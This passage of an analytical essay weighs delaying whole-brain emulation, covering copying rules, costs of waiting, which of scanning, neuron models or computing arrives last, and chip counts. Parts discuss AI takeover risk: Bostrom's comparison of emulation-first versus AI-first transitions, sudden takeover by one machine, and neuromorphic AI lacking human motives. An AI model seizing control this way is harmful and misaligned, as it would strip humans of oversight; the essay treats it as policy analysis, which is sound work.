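Politicians could start compensating humans for lost wages after the transition had begun, using the tax on copies that Hanson suggested. He acknowledged that each copy paying the tax would be poorer than the humans who received it. Copies with political power might reasonably refuse to pay. Later compensation therefore works only if humans keep enough power to collect the tax, and the argument for waiting is that humans may lose that power.

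All of this assumes that emulations have interests. Caplan complains that Hanson based an entire book on the assumption that emulations are as human as anyone else. If emulations feel nothing, deleting a million of them wrongs nobody, and much of the harm disappears. The loss of power remains, because software that acts exactly like a person defending her property is just as hard to dislodge whether or not it feels anything.

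Delay can be hard to undo too. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) lists ways a pause in AI development could go wrong, and several apply equally to emulation. A moratorium that politicians present as brief could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. The authorities might also build a strong apparatus of control to enforce it and keep using it afterwards. Still, on reversibility alone, waiting is the better option, because voters in a functioning democracy can repeal a bad ban, but there is no humane way to remove a billion emulated people.

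### Whether anyone would use the time

A delay is useful if it lengthens the period between the start of serious work on copying rules and the start of mass copying. Suppose the work takes eight years, and governments will begin it only when a laboratory emulates a monkey's brain, which happens five years before mass copying. The rules will then be three years late. If governments delay all brain research by ten years, starting today, the monkey emulation and mass copying both happen ten years later, and the rules are still three years late. If they impose the ten-year delay after the monkey emulation instead, the rules are ready seven years early.

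Hanson describes three views in the blog post *Hurry Or Delay Ems?*. Some people want to delay emulations to allow more time to think about them. Others want visible projects to start sooner, because they fear that nobody will think seriously about the subject until then. Still others think early publicity makes such changes go worse, as they believe it did with nanotechnology. Hanson "weakly" estimates that neither delay nor early publicity would bring much benefit.

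His own career suggests that people are slow to take an interest. A few years after the 1994 paper, he tried some formal modelling in related areas and found that economists hardly cared. Colleagues advised him that continuing would hurt his academic career, so he worked on other things until he had tenure. In his closing statement to Hughes, he described himself as the only economist in recent years to have explored the social dynamics of emulation. Politicians still have little to notice, since fewer than 500 people worldwide work specifically on the technology.

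Concern about AI may draw attention to copying sooner. The American laws on AI personhood show that legislators will act before anyone has a working emulation, but those laws do not limit copying. Hughes predicted that if most people came to believe Hanson's forecast, they would try to ban emulation altogether.

Even if people used the time, they might not agree on anything. Hanson repeatedly asked Hughes who would count as poor in a world of emulations. A single copy would earn far less than any human but might belong to a family of a million copies that was rich as a whole. Many humans, despite earning more, would be poorer than copies relative to what it costs to stay alive. Hughes first replied that "Rich to Poor will do nicely", then admitted that the problem troubled him and wondered whether legislatures might need one chamber to represent personalities and another to represent bodies.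 Brin thought it was too early to prescribe anything because people first had to understand how copies would compete.

Some of the knowledge needed to govern copying can come only from working emulations, such as how quickly copies of one person come to disagree. Bostrom makes a similar assumption about AI. In his model, safety researchers make moderate progress while they have only precursors to study, then very rapid progress for a few weeks or months once the real system exists. Progress stays fast for about another year, then slows. In many of his scenarios, the best policy is to develop the system quickly and then pause, often for a few months to a few years, before deploying it widely.

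Those rates of progress are assumptions, and research on software safety may be a poor guide to legislation. But if copying rules follow roughly the same pattern, the time to delay is after the first emulations work and before anyone may copy them freely. Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too soon, people may conclude that it achieved nothing and refuse to pause later, when it would help.

### What waiting would cost

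About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and emulation might save some of them. In *Hurry Or Delay Ems?* Hanson notes that an emulation with enough money need never die. The early benefits would be tiny, since a single scan might occupy thousands of microscopes for a year. But a year's delay would also push back everything that followed. If emulation eventually became available to everyone who was dying, each year of delay would mean that roughly 62 million more people died without the chance to use it.

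That number is too high if emulation does not preserve the person. Hanson accepts that if scanning really kills people, this may be a reason for delay. The number is also too high if people can wait. Prisco hoped for a brain scan in his lifetime but planned to rely on cryonics, the low-temperature storage of the dead, if the technology came too late. If cryonics worked and most people could afford it, those who died during the delay could still be emulated later.

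How much these deaths should count is a moral question on which philosophers divide. A person-affecting view considers the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal view also counts everyone who might exist later. Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view to examine the timing of superintelligent AI. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that a successful AI could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the AI kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when:

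(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

The inequality holds for any *x* below about 97%. Bostrom leaves emulation out of the calculation, but he mentions that people with backup copies might live far longer than 1,400 years.

This compares acting at once with never acting. To estimate how long waiting might be worthwhile, suppose that an emulation transition today would carry a 20% risk of killing everyone, that work on copying rules would reduce this risk by less each year, and that some other disaster has a 0.1% chance each year of ending civilization. Forty years of remaining life corresponds to a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, although people who are now young face most of that risk in old age. All of these numbers are invented except Bostrom's 40 years.

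| Years of waiting | Risk from the transition | Chance that a person now alive survives to benefit | Chance that civilization survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 1 | 16% | 81.9% | 83.9% |
| 2 | 14% | 81.8% | 85.8% |
| 3 | 13% | 80.6% | 86.7% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 79.1% | 87.2% |

People now alive do best with a wait of about a year. The rules get better in the second year, but ordinary deaths slightly outweigh the improvement. Civilization's chances are still rising after four years, because other people will be born to replace those who die. Both results follow a rule that Bostrom attributes to Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), which is to stop waiting when the yearly proportional gain in safety falls to the yearly background risk. That risk is 2.5% for an individual and 0.1% for civilization. Binder was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent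 could be a rational gamble for humanity, and he worried that people who cared only about their own survival should be willing to accept more.

Better medicine would bring the two views together. If the yearly chance of dying fell from 2.5% to 0.25%, people now alive would also gain from a fourth year of waiting. Katja Grace makes the general point in *Superintelligence 27*, her reading-group notes on Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Once people have a reasonable chance of very long lives by some other route, they have much more to lose from a catastrophe and should be careful about trading safety for speed.

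The living also disagree about timing. Bostrom observes that the old and the sick should generally prefer an earlier date than the young and healthy, since they have less time to wait. For emulation, differences in wealth would deepen the disagreement. A 30-year-old lawyer without savings has decades left to live and a wage to lose, while an 80-year-old shareholder would gain from both earlier emulation and cheaper labour. People's preferences also depend on how large they think the risk is. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström, who is 58, worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65. He calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent".

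Concern for existing people does not necessarily favour speed. Hughes gave rights only to existing people and concluded that governments should slow the transition, because he saw emulations as a threat to those people. Bostrom's model supports the opposite conclusion about AI because it treats the technology as existing people's best hope of survival. He does not endorse the person-affecting view outright. When a critic objected to the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he replied that the view might be one part of a more plausible, complex view. A footnote in the paper cites his 2003 finding that, on an impersonal view, even very long delays can be best if they reduce the risk of human extinction.

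### Future people and other disasters

Hanson shows that concern for future people can also favour speed. He expects emulations to be numerous and to have lives worth living, so a delay postpones a great deal of good. A commenter on *Hurry Or Delay Ems?* replied that the era Hanson describes would last only a few years in one solar system, which is negligible beside trillions of years across the accessible universe. The reply seems right if we add up welfare over the whole future, because a small improvement in how the transition turns out would then outweigh a ten-year delay to almost any number of emulated lives.

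Disasters during the wait matter more, because they could end that future. Hanson argues that richer and more capable civilizations are better at surviving most disasters, and that emulations would survive a pandemic especially well. The first emulations would still need human technicians to replace their chips and keep the power on, so this protection would come only when emulations could run an economy by themselves.

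Some writers argue from astronomy that such disasters are likelier than they look. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars but have never seen a sign that any civilization has spread among them, so at least one step on the way from a lifeless planet to a spacefaring civilization, known as the Great Filter, must be extremely hard. If it lies ahead of humanity, something will probably stop us too. A hostile AI is unlikely to be this obstacle, since it could colonize space as visibly as its makers would have. In *Superintelligence 27*, Kenzi Amodei concludes that people should worry more about other disasters, particularly those that could come before AI. One reader objected that an AI might destroy its makers and then stay where it was. The hard step may also lie in the past, in the origin of life for example, in which case the lack of visible civilizations is no reason to hurry.

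Hanson collected all these considerations in *Hurry Or Delay Ems?* and said roughly how much weight he gave each, except the last two, which he added from readers' comments.

| Consideration | What it favours | Hanson's view |
|---|---|---|
| Emulated lives at subsistence wages are either an abomination or a great good | Depends on the answer | Confident that the lives would be numerous and worth living |
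| Delay gives more time for thought, but serious thought may need visible projects | Either | Weakly expects little benefit from delay or early publicity |
| Richer civilizations survive disasters better | Speed | One of the two strongest points |
| The transition is more or less disruptive depending on which input matures last | Faster scanning and neuron models | The strongest point |
| Nobody can yet prove in advance that a self-improving AI is under control | Delay | Less weight, because he thinks a sudden takeover by one machine unlikely |
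| Many fast emulations could control an AI better than humans could | Speed | Less weight, for the same reason |
| The Great Filter raises estimates of other dangers more than of AI | Less concern about AI | A further reason to discount the two points about AI |
| Regulators may need time to organize before competition changes human values | Delay | No weight given |
| Emulations need not die, unless emulation itself kills | Speed, or delay if it kills | No weight given |

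On balance, Hanson wanted to speed up research on neuron models most, and scanning less. This ranking depends heavily on a few judgements. Someone who accepted his facts but thought a sudden AI takeover likely would give much more weight to controlling AI, which is a consideration on both sides of the argument. The extra lives would not count as a benefit to anyone who agreed with Hughes about possible people.

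The table also assumes that emulations come before AI. If they arrive a year after AI, they cannot help anyone control the first self-improving systems, and they add little wealth to an economy in which AI already does the work for a few cents. Delaying them would then protect few jobs. It would also cause few deaths if AI had already found treatments for ageing, because people could survive the wait for emulation.

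## Slowing brain scanning, neuron models or computers

A government that wanted emulations to arrive later would have to slow brain scanning, neuron models or computers. The idea of steering technology in this way goes back to Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). He argued that nobody could permanently prevent a technology with large commercial potential, but that people could affect how fast each technology advanced, and so which came first. He recommended differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. For example, he wanted defences against nanotechnology weapons in place before many independent powers could build them.

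Protective technologies for emulation might include software that finds unregistered copies in a data centre and hardware that blocks stolen brain states from running. Getting these ten years sooner would help as much as getting emulations ten years later, without making patients wait for treatments. Delaying both by ten years would achieve nothing, because the gap between them would stay the same.

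### The input that arrives last

An emulation needs brain scanning, neuron models and computers, so nobody can run one until the last of the three is ready. Suppose, for illustration, that computers would be good enough in 2030, scanning in 2045 and neuron models in 2050. If a government slowed neuron models by ten years, emulation would arrive ten years later, in 2060. Slowing scanning by ten years would delay emulation by only five years, to 2055, and slowing computers by ten years would not delay it at all.

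| Input slowed by ten years | Computers ready | Scanning ready | Neuron models ready | First emulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2030 | 2045 | 2050 | 2050 |
| Computers | 2040 | 2045 | 2050 | 2050 |
| Scanning | 2030 | 2055 | 2050 | 2055 |
| Neuron models | 2030 | 2045 | 2060 | 2060 |

Slowing computers doesn't delay emulation at all, slowing scanning delays it by five years, and slowing neuron models delays it by the full ten. The order in which the three technologies are ready also affects how sudden the transition is, because computers keep getting cheaper until the other two are ready.

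Slower scanning would probably delay neuron models too, because researchers use wiring maps to build and test them, so the inputs are less separate than the table suggests. Still, a government choosing what to slow would first need to know which input is furthest behind.

### What researchers have mapped and modelled

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the online summary of their report, review progress in five animals. One of the authors, Philip Shiu, owns shares in Eon Systems, a company that is trying to build emulations. Combined with details from Schons's essay, the summary gives this picture:

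| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Best models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | All, in about ten worms | Basic behaviours in a simulated body |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished in 2025 | Basic models of the whole brain |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | All | Responses of the neurons involved in feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre out of about 440 | Small regions, such as 50,000 neurons of visual cortex |
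| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre out of more than a million | All neurons, with simplified rules and guessed wiring |

Wiring maps have improved quickly. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced what it called the largest brain map to date, covering the brain and central nervous system of a male fruit fly. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost per neuron fell from about $16,500 for the first worm map, in the 1980s, to about $100 for recent maps of small animals.

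Mammal brains are harder to map than fly brains because their neurons are bigger and have more branches. Software traces each neuron through the images, then a person corrects its mistakes. According to Schons, the corrections take 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron. He estimates that this proofreading costs about $1,000 per rodent neuron. At that price, proofreading a human brain would cost $86 trillion. To map one for a billion dollars, researchers would have to cut the total cost to about a cent per neuron.

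Schons expects software to do nearly all the proofreading soon. Google's PATHFINDER program has already cut the human work about 80-fold, and the nonprofit E11 Bio labels each neuron with its own combination of proteins so that software can distinguish neighbouring cells. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust projected that a complete map of a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and cost more than $7 billion. Schons now thinks about five years and $100 million would be enough.

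Neuron models are further behind because researchers can't record enough living cells. The best recordings capture about half of a worm's neurons for a few minutes, and about a million of a mouse's 70 million. Zanichelli and colleagues expect coverage of larger brains to remain limited for the foreseeable future. Researchers would therefore have to work out how a cell behaves from its shape and molecules, which nobody yet knows how to do in general. Most models also leave out the lasting changes in synapses that let a brain learn.

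Computers are closer to ready than brain scanning or neuron models. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 GPUs, at 1/120th of real speed. They extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, between a tenth and a fifth of the real number. The simulation was slow mainly because the GPUs spent most of their time waiting for messages from one another. Schons's estimate of 20,000 GPUs per human brain assumes better hardware and neurons as simple as those in the Fudan simulation.

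His guess of the late 2040s for a human emulation depends on success with smaller brains. He thinks a good emulation of a fly or a larval fish could arrive in three to eight years, and a convincing mouse in the 2030s for about a billion dollars. The first human emulation would then cost tens of billions. He calls these estimates optimistic and says the costs could easily be ten times higher, with the mouse arriving a decade later and the human 20 to 50 years later. That puts the first human emulation anywhere from the late 2040s to about 2100. A ten-year delay would be small compared with this uncertainty, and nobody could be sure afterwards how much of the wait was due to deliberate slowing.

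### The dispute over the uploaded fly

In March 2026, Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked around, groomed itself and ate. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, the company's chief executive, Andregg (2026), reported "91% behavior accuracy" from a very simple neuron model and a map of connections, with the number of synapses in each and which neurons excite or inhibit others. He concluded that the wiring holds much of the information and that the neuron model matters less. If that were true of humans, neuron models would be nearly ready and scanning would be the input to slow.

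The video is weak evidence for this. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains how the system works. When the virtual fly touches sugar or gets dusty, the program activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model. After the model runs for 15 milliseconds, the program reads a few neurons that Eon's staff picked by hand and turns their activity into a command such as "go forward" or "groom". A separate model of the fly's body, already trained by other researchers to walk and groom, carries out the command. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord carry out such commands, and Eon simulated none of them. A three-line script that made the same body model groom when dusty, eat when it found sugar and otherwise walk would have produced much the same video.

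The Carboncopies Foundation, which itself promotes brain emulation, makes a similar criticism in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*. It argues that even random signals could produce fly-like movement in such a body. It says an emulation should be judged by whether its neurons fire in the same patterns as a living fly's, including when the fly is doing nothing in particular. Andregg acknowledged some of the problems, including that his fly can't form long-term memories.

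The brain model that Eon borrowed, which Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, provides better evidence that wiring matters. It correctly predicted which neurons respond to certain tastes and touches, and identified the pathways behind feeding and grooming, though these are a small part of what a fly does. The new male map could support a harder test because it covers the brain and nerve cord of a single animal, according to Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome*. Researchers could try to make the simulated nerve cord control walking.

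A reader of the article on Eon argued that crude neuron models should be good enough for large brains, because each neuron matters less when there are many. Another replied that perhaps a millionth of a gram of LSD in the brain is enough to change how a person thinks. For emulated workers, the second reader's argument is stronger, because random errors in billions of neurons may cancel out, but an error in the rule they all follow will not. An emulated lawyer who argued well for a minute and then became confused would be worth little to an employer. On present evidence, neuron models are more likely than scanning to arrive last, at least for emulations that can learn and hold a job.

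Another kind of project would not need a detailed scan. Researchers at Stanford plan to collect data over five years and train a "digital twin" of the human brain on it, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), which also reports doubts about its usefulness and feasibility. Such a model could predict a brain's activity without reproducing the causes of that activity, and would then be a simulation rather than an emulation. A law that controlled only scanning would not cover this work.

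### Scanning as a point of control

Scanning would be the easiest input to inspect because it needs a factory. The 2026 memo on emulation and AI estimated that scanning a human brain in one year would take about 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 technicians, or an equivalent number of robots. Technicians would cut the brain into about 1.2 million blocks, each a cubic millimetre. They would soak each block in a gel that swells in water until the block was 16 to 24 millimetres across, stain it to show particular proteins and photograph it under a light microscope. Preparing and imaging one block takes four or five days, so thousands would be in process at once.

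Manufacturers now make a few hundred suitable research microscopes a year. At 400 a year, making 16,000 would take 40 years, so an order that large would attract attention. A government might hide such a project, but a university or a small company could not. The memo puts the cost at about $4 billion with efficient equipment. The older method, electron microscopy, would cost around $100 billion. Schons also estimates $100 billion for the first human wiring map, by multiplying the cost of a mouse map by about a thousand.

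Banning the microscopes themselves would do a lot of damage, because biologists also use them to study how diseases change cells. The neuroscientist Davi Bock, whose laboratory took 21 million images for the fruit fly map, wants to apply the same technology across biology, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). Schons hopes that accurate brain models will let researchers try some experiments on a computer before repeating them in living animals or people, for example in mental health research. Slowing this work to prevent something that may be decades away would be hard to defend to patients.

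Regulators could instead limit the amount of tissue, for example by requiring a licence to image more than 1,000 cubic millimetres of any one human brain in enough detail to see its synapses. That is a thousand times the largest volume anyone has mapped so far, but less than a tenth of one per cent of a brain. At the speed the memo assumes, 13 microscopes could image that much in a year, so an ordinary medical laboratory would rarely reach the limit. The rule would not affect mouse research, but a project to emulate a particular person would need a licence almost at once.

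Such a limit would have a gap, though. Schons expects the first human emulations to combine data from many people. Under the rule, a company could image 1,000 cubic millimetres from each of 1,200 brains, gathering as much data as a whole brain contains. The pieces would not combine to reproduce anyone's memories, but they might be enough to train a generic worker, and a generic lawyer would compete for the same clients as a copy of Ann. Regulators could close the gap by counting all the human tissue that each company imaged, but they would then have to exempt large medical studies and decide which companies were really conducting one.

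Scanning controls could also become less effective as the technology improves. The figure of 16,000 microscopes already assumes that engineers will combine fast optics with the best chemistry, which nobody has yet done at the necessary resolution. With today's equipment, the same scan would take 900,000 microscopes. If engineers later made the process another hundred times faster than the memo assumes, 160 would be enough, and a scanning project would fit inside a large research institute. Also, someone needs to scan Ann only once. Once she is a file, controls on microscopes have no effect on how many copies of her run, so they can postpone the first emulation of a person but can't replace copying rules.

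### Controlling the other two inputs

Neuron models would be harder to control because the work happens in many small laboratories. A researcher who inserts a glass electrode into a neuron to see how a drug affects it is collecting the same kind of data that an emulation needs. A successful model would also be harder to contain. Each person needs a separate scan, but human neurons probably learn by much the same rules in everyone, so one published set of rules could serve everybody.

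Funding offers more leverage than inspection would. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the field has fewer than 5,000 people, even counting overlapping areas of neuroscience and computing, and that the presence or absence of any one of them can shape its direction. A few large funders could slow the field by supporting other work. Learning the rules neurons follow could also be expensive, and nobody has yet tried to work out the full rules for even one type of neuron. The memo estimates that a million measurements of how neurons change would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5 to $10 billion, but it does not settle how many researchers would need.

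One drawback of withdrawing public money is that private companies would do a larger share of the remaining work. Deutscher (2026), in *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos*, describes Flourish, a well-funded company with no interest in emulating people. It wants to find out how the brain uses so little power and to build AI on the same principles.

The case for slowing computers is weak. According to Schons, a home gaming computer can already run simple models of all the neurons in a fly's brain, and a model of a human brain would fit in a large data centre. Restricting chips would hold back AI and most other software, even though other inputs to emulation will arrive later than computing power. Governments would have a better reason to restrict chips because of AI, and slower emulation would then be a side effect.

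### How brain research could speed up AI

Some people want to slow emulation research because they worry, apart from any concern about copying, that it will help AI developers long before it produces a whole-brain emulation. Along the way, researchers will make partial emulations, which are models of some part or function of the brain. Examples include a very accurate model of a single neuron and a model of how a patch of cortex learns.

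A recent post on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that emulation research is harmful by default. Its author thinks a complete human emulation would be very valuable, because it would have human values and might help prevent a catastrophe from AI. But some features of the brain are much easier to copy than others, so the author expects a long period in which researchers can copy some of what makes brains intelligent but can't copy a person. AI developers have more money and more practice at turning such ideas into products. On this view, the research does harm when it has solved between 5% and 95% of the problem, and most projects that make progress will stop in that range.

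The post considers several ways around this. A single secret project might develop a human emulation without publishing anything, but the author doubts that a project that large could avoid leaks. Researchers might try to copy the brain without understanding it, but they would still test their methods on small pieces first, and anyone able to copy a whole brain could already copy a piece of cortex. They might use machine learning to fill the gaps in their data, but the result could then work well while becoming less human, which would remove the main reason for wanting an emulation. They could also leave out learning and model only the brain's fast electrical signals. The author expects such a model to behave like a person for perhaps 30 seconds, which would make it about as useful as existing language models.

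Companies want to learn the brain's methods. Flourish is setting up its own neuroscience laboratory with electron microscopes and expects a breakthrough within five years. One of the three uses Andregg lists for emulation is discovering the "intelligence algorithms" that evolution produced. Hanson and Sandberg advise his company.

Wanting these methods is not the same as benefiting from them, and neuroscience has contributed little to recent AI. The memo gives this a rough number. It assumes that neuroscience accounts for 3% of AI progress, and that $100 million is about 7% of what the world spends each year on the relevant kinds of neuroscience. Spending another $100 million on emulation research would then add:

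0.03 × 0.07 × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days

AI would arrive about a day sooner. Under lower and higher assumptions, the estimate ranges from 0.2 to 4 days. The highest estimate includes a 20% chance per decade that neuroscience will supply a missing idea worth five years of AI progress.

By the same arithmetic, the $500 million that Flourish raised would bring AI forward by about four days, and a $10 billion emulation project would bring it forward by about 11 weeks. These figures are less reliable than the original estimate, because the 3% is an average over research that was mostly not trying to improve AI. The forum post's author also responds to the argument from history, saying that neuroscience has given AI developers little so far because neuroscientists have not yet got very far, and that a field close to emulating a person would have more to offer. This is a fair objection to using the estimate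 for a huge project near success, but it applies much less to a field of 500 people who can't yet emulate a worm. Slowing that field to delay AI by a day would not be worthwhile if it also delayed any useful medicine.

Anyone who wants to limit the spillover could be selective about which research to slow. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes defended mapping the brain's wiring in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), where "x-risk" means a risk to humanity's survival. He thinks the dangerous knowledge is how the brain learns, and that people can map the wiring without discovering this. He also hopes that maps of the deeper parts of the brain will help explain human social instincts, which designers might want to reproduce in an AI. The forum post's author partly agrees, but suspects that any research powerful enough to lead to an emulation will produce something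 dangerous first.

Byrnes's view suggests speeding up scanning and leaving the rules of learning until last. Hanson's ranking was the reverse, and he most wanted to speed up research on neuron models. He wanted a gradual transition to emulation and gave little weight to a sudden AI takeover, which is the main thing Byrnes wants to avoid. A government could not follow both recommendations, so it would first have to decide whether emulation or AI was the greater danger.

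### Bostrom's two transitions

Bostrom discussed that choice in *Superintelligence* (2014). The case for promoting emulation was that emulations would have human motives and that people would understand their abilities better than those of an unfamiliar AI. But emulations would probably develop AI more capable than themselves. A world that reached emulations first would then have to survive two dangerous transitions, while a world that went straight to AI would face only one.

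The comparison is easy to write down. Let *e* be the chance that the emulation transition ends in catastrophe. Let *a* be the chance that the AI transition does so if humans face it without emulations, and *b* the chance if emulations come first and help. Emulations first is the safer order when:

*e* + (1 − *e*) × *b* < *a*

Suppose that going straight to AI carries a 20% risk, and that developing emulations first would cut this to 10%, perhaps because thousands of fast emulated researchers could work on controlling AI. If the emulation transition carries a 5% risk of its own, the total is 14.5%, and developing emulations first is safer. If it carries a 15% risk, the total is 23.5%, and going straight to AI is safer. The two routes are equally risky when the emulation transition's own risk is about 11%. These numbers are invented, but if good copying rules did reduce that risk from 15% to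 5%, they would change which technology people should want first.

Bostrom thought the spillover into AI was a strong reason not to promote emulation. People trying to build emulations might instead produce what he called neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without copying a whole person. He feared this would be the worst of the three outcomes, because it could be as powerful as other AI but lack both human motives and a design that anyone properly understood. If neuromorphic AI carried a 30% risk in the example, and the emulation transition a 5% risk, promoting emulation would be a mistake if it had more than about a 35% chance of producing neuromorphic AI instead.

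He concluded that promoting emulation made sense for someone who was very pessimistic about people's ability to control AI built from scratch, but not very worried about neuromorphic AI, a world with many competing powers or the second transition. That person would also expect emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time if nobody intervened, and would want superintelligence to arrive neither very early nor very late.

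The condition about timing now looks false, because AI is so far ahead of brain emulation. Promoting emulation would not make it arrive before AI unless governments also stopped AI development for many years, and slowing emulation would not change the order.

Slowing emulation research might not change the date of the first emulations by much. The memo estimates that if human-level AI arrives in five to ten years, another $100 million spent on emulation research before then would bring emulations forward by about nine days, because AI would later redo most of the work faster. Withholding the money would presumably delay them by a similar amount. Even with human-level AI, growing neurons and building microscopes would take months, so a government that wanted to delay emulations at that stage would do better to control the equipment than the research.

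## Why a later transition could be more sudden

If a government slowed brain scanning or neuron models, computers would keep improving. By the time somebody ran the first emulation, the world would have more chips at lower prices, and whoever held the emulation's file could make many copies at once. The computing power already in place by then is called a hardware overhang. The most serious objection to delay is that this overhang could make the change faster, when people who want to wait mostly fear a change too fast for legislators to follow.

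### Hanson's case against waiting

In 1994 Hanson expected a delay to increase inequality between the first people scanned and latecomers, because computers would keep getting cheaper while politicians held up the rest of the technology. If hardware is so cheap that even the earliest emulations run very fast, or if a scan costs far more than a copy, the first few people scanned will have lower costs, more experience, and a record that employers trust. He imagined billions of copies of the first few dozen people filling almost every kind of job, while others who were just as able found no work.

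The 2026 memo on emulation and AI put the cost of scanning one human brain at about $4 billion, and the computer needed to run it at 20,000 H100s (an H100 is an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power). The research group Epoch AI put the 2025 price of an H100 at $26,000, which makes the computer about $520 million. An investor who had already scanned one lawyer could spend another $4 billion on scanning a second, or on computers for seven or eight more copies of the first. If chip prices kept falling at the recent rate for ten more years, the same money would buy computers for about 415 copies, and scanning a second lawyer would be much harder to justify.

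That comparison assumes the cost of scanning stays at $4 billion. A restriction on scanning might well keep it there, but a delay that held back only neuron models would let scanning get cheaper too, and the effect on inequality would be smaller.

The first lawyer's advantage in experience depends on how fast she runs. If the second lawyer is scanned a year after her, and she runs at five times human speed, she is five years ahead. Hanson's essay describes emulations running about 260 times faster than humans, which would put her 260 years ahead. By the memo's estimate, five times is near the limit for current chips, because all 20,000 chips have to exchange signals after every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, and adding chips does not make the signals travel faster.

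Hanson thought that after a delay, the supporting technologies would be more mature when emulation arrived, so the change would come faster and carry a greater risk of military and social instability. He advised researchers to speed up the technology.

### How many copies the world's chips could run

The number of copies that could run at the start is the number of suitable chips in the world divided by the number each emulation needs.

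The memo derives its figure of 20,000 from 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses. A program that updated every synapse 10,000 times a second would do 1.4 × 10¹⁹ calculations a second. An H100 can do about 6.7 × 10¹³ a second on this kind of work, so the calculations alone would require about 209,000 chips. Moving data in and out of memory would raise that to between 400,000 and a million.

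Most of those updates would be wasted, because a neuron in the cortex fires only one to five times a second and little happens at its synapses in between. If the program updates a synapse only when a signal arrives, it needs far fewer calculations, and memory becomes the limit. Storing the state of all the synapses takes about 3.5 million gigabytes, which would fill about 44,000 H100 chips at 80 gigabytes each. The memo reduces this to roughly 20,000 by assuming that programmers can leave out many of the weakest synapses, which nobody has tested on a realistic model of a brain. Its full range is 10,000 to 40,000 chips.

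It also projects that the world will have the equivalent of 40 million H100s at the end of 2026. Then:

40,000,000 ÷ 20,000 = 2,000 copies

The 40 million comes from a forecast, but it is consistent with a count of actual sales. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported more than 15 million in January, and Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during 2025. Growth of 2.5 to 3 times since January would give 38 to 45 million. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1.5 million H100 equivalents and could run 75 emulations.

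According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. If sales keep growing at that rate, the total stock of computing power will eventually grow at the same rate, and three years of delay would raise the number of copies from 2,000 to about 31,000. If the stock kept tripling each year, as it did in 2025, the number would be 54,000.

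Raw computing power may be the wrong measure, since an emulation runs out of memory first. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. The higher figure comes from an index that also includes memory and communication between chips. Three years of 4.6-fold annual growth would allow about 195,000 copies, though one year's growth is weak evidence of a trend.

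None of these rates can last long. Chips get about 49% more powerful per dollar each year, so sales of computing power can grow 2.5-fold a year only if buyers also spend about 68% more each year. They spent roughly $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Ten years of such growth would take that above $10 trillion a quarter, more than the American economy now produces in a quarter. So the 19 million copies that a ten-year delay would allow at 2.5-fold growth are not a serious forecast. If spending levelled off and the stock of computing power grew only as fast as chips improve, ten years would allow about 108,000 copies.

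These totals also require owners to switch every AI chip in the world to running emulations. If they switched 1% of today's chips, those chips could run 20 copies rather than 2,000.

### When an emulated hour costs less than a human one

Even if there are enough chips to run emulations, people may not want to rent them for this purpose. At the memo's prices, an hour of emulated work costs $8,000 to $40,000, depending on how fast the emulation runs, which is 40 to 200 times a senior professional's hourly rate of $200.

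If computing halves in price every two years, a 40-fold fall takes 10.6 years and a 200-fold fall takes 15.3. So if someone had a working emulation today, emulations would cost too much for ordinary jobs for the next 11 to 15 years. Legislators could spend those years watching a few of them and writing copying rules. A ten-year delay would use up most of that time. The first emulation would then cost $250 to $1,250 an hour, and mass copying could follow within a few months to about five years.

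Prices have recently fallen a little faster than that. Epoch AI found that, across all AI chips sold, peak performance per dollar spent rose 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%.

| Yearly gain in computing per dollar | Years until a 40-fold fall | Years until a 200-fold fall | Emulated hour after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 12.0 | 17.2 | $370–$1,850 |
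| 41% (halving every two years) | 10.6 | 15.3 | $250–$1,250 |
| 49% | 9.3 | 13.3 | $150–$740 |
| 66% | 7.3 | 10.5 | $50–$250 |

If performance per dollar grows 49% a year, the gap closes in 9 to 13 years, so it might close completely during a ten-year delay. But 49% is an average, and growth has been very uneven. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year from 2023 to the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's next generation of chips. Extrapolating from the first period would have put mass use 63 to 91 years away. Epoch AI also measures peak calculations per dollar of purchase price, whereas an emulation depends more on memory, and a firm might rent chips rather than buy them.

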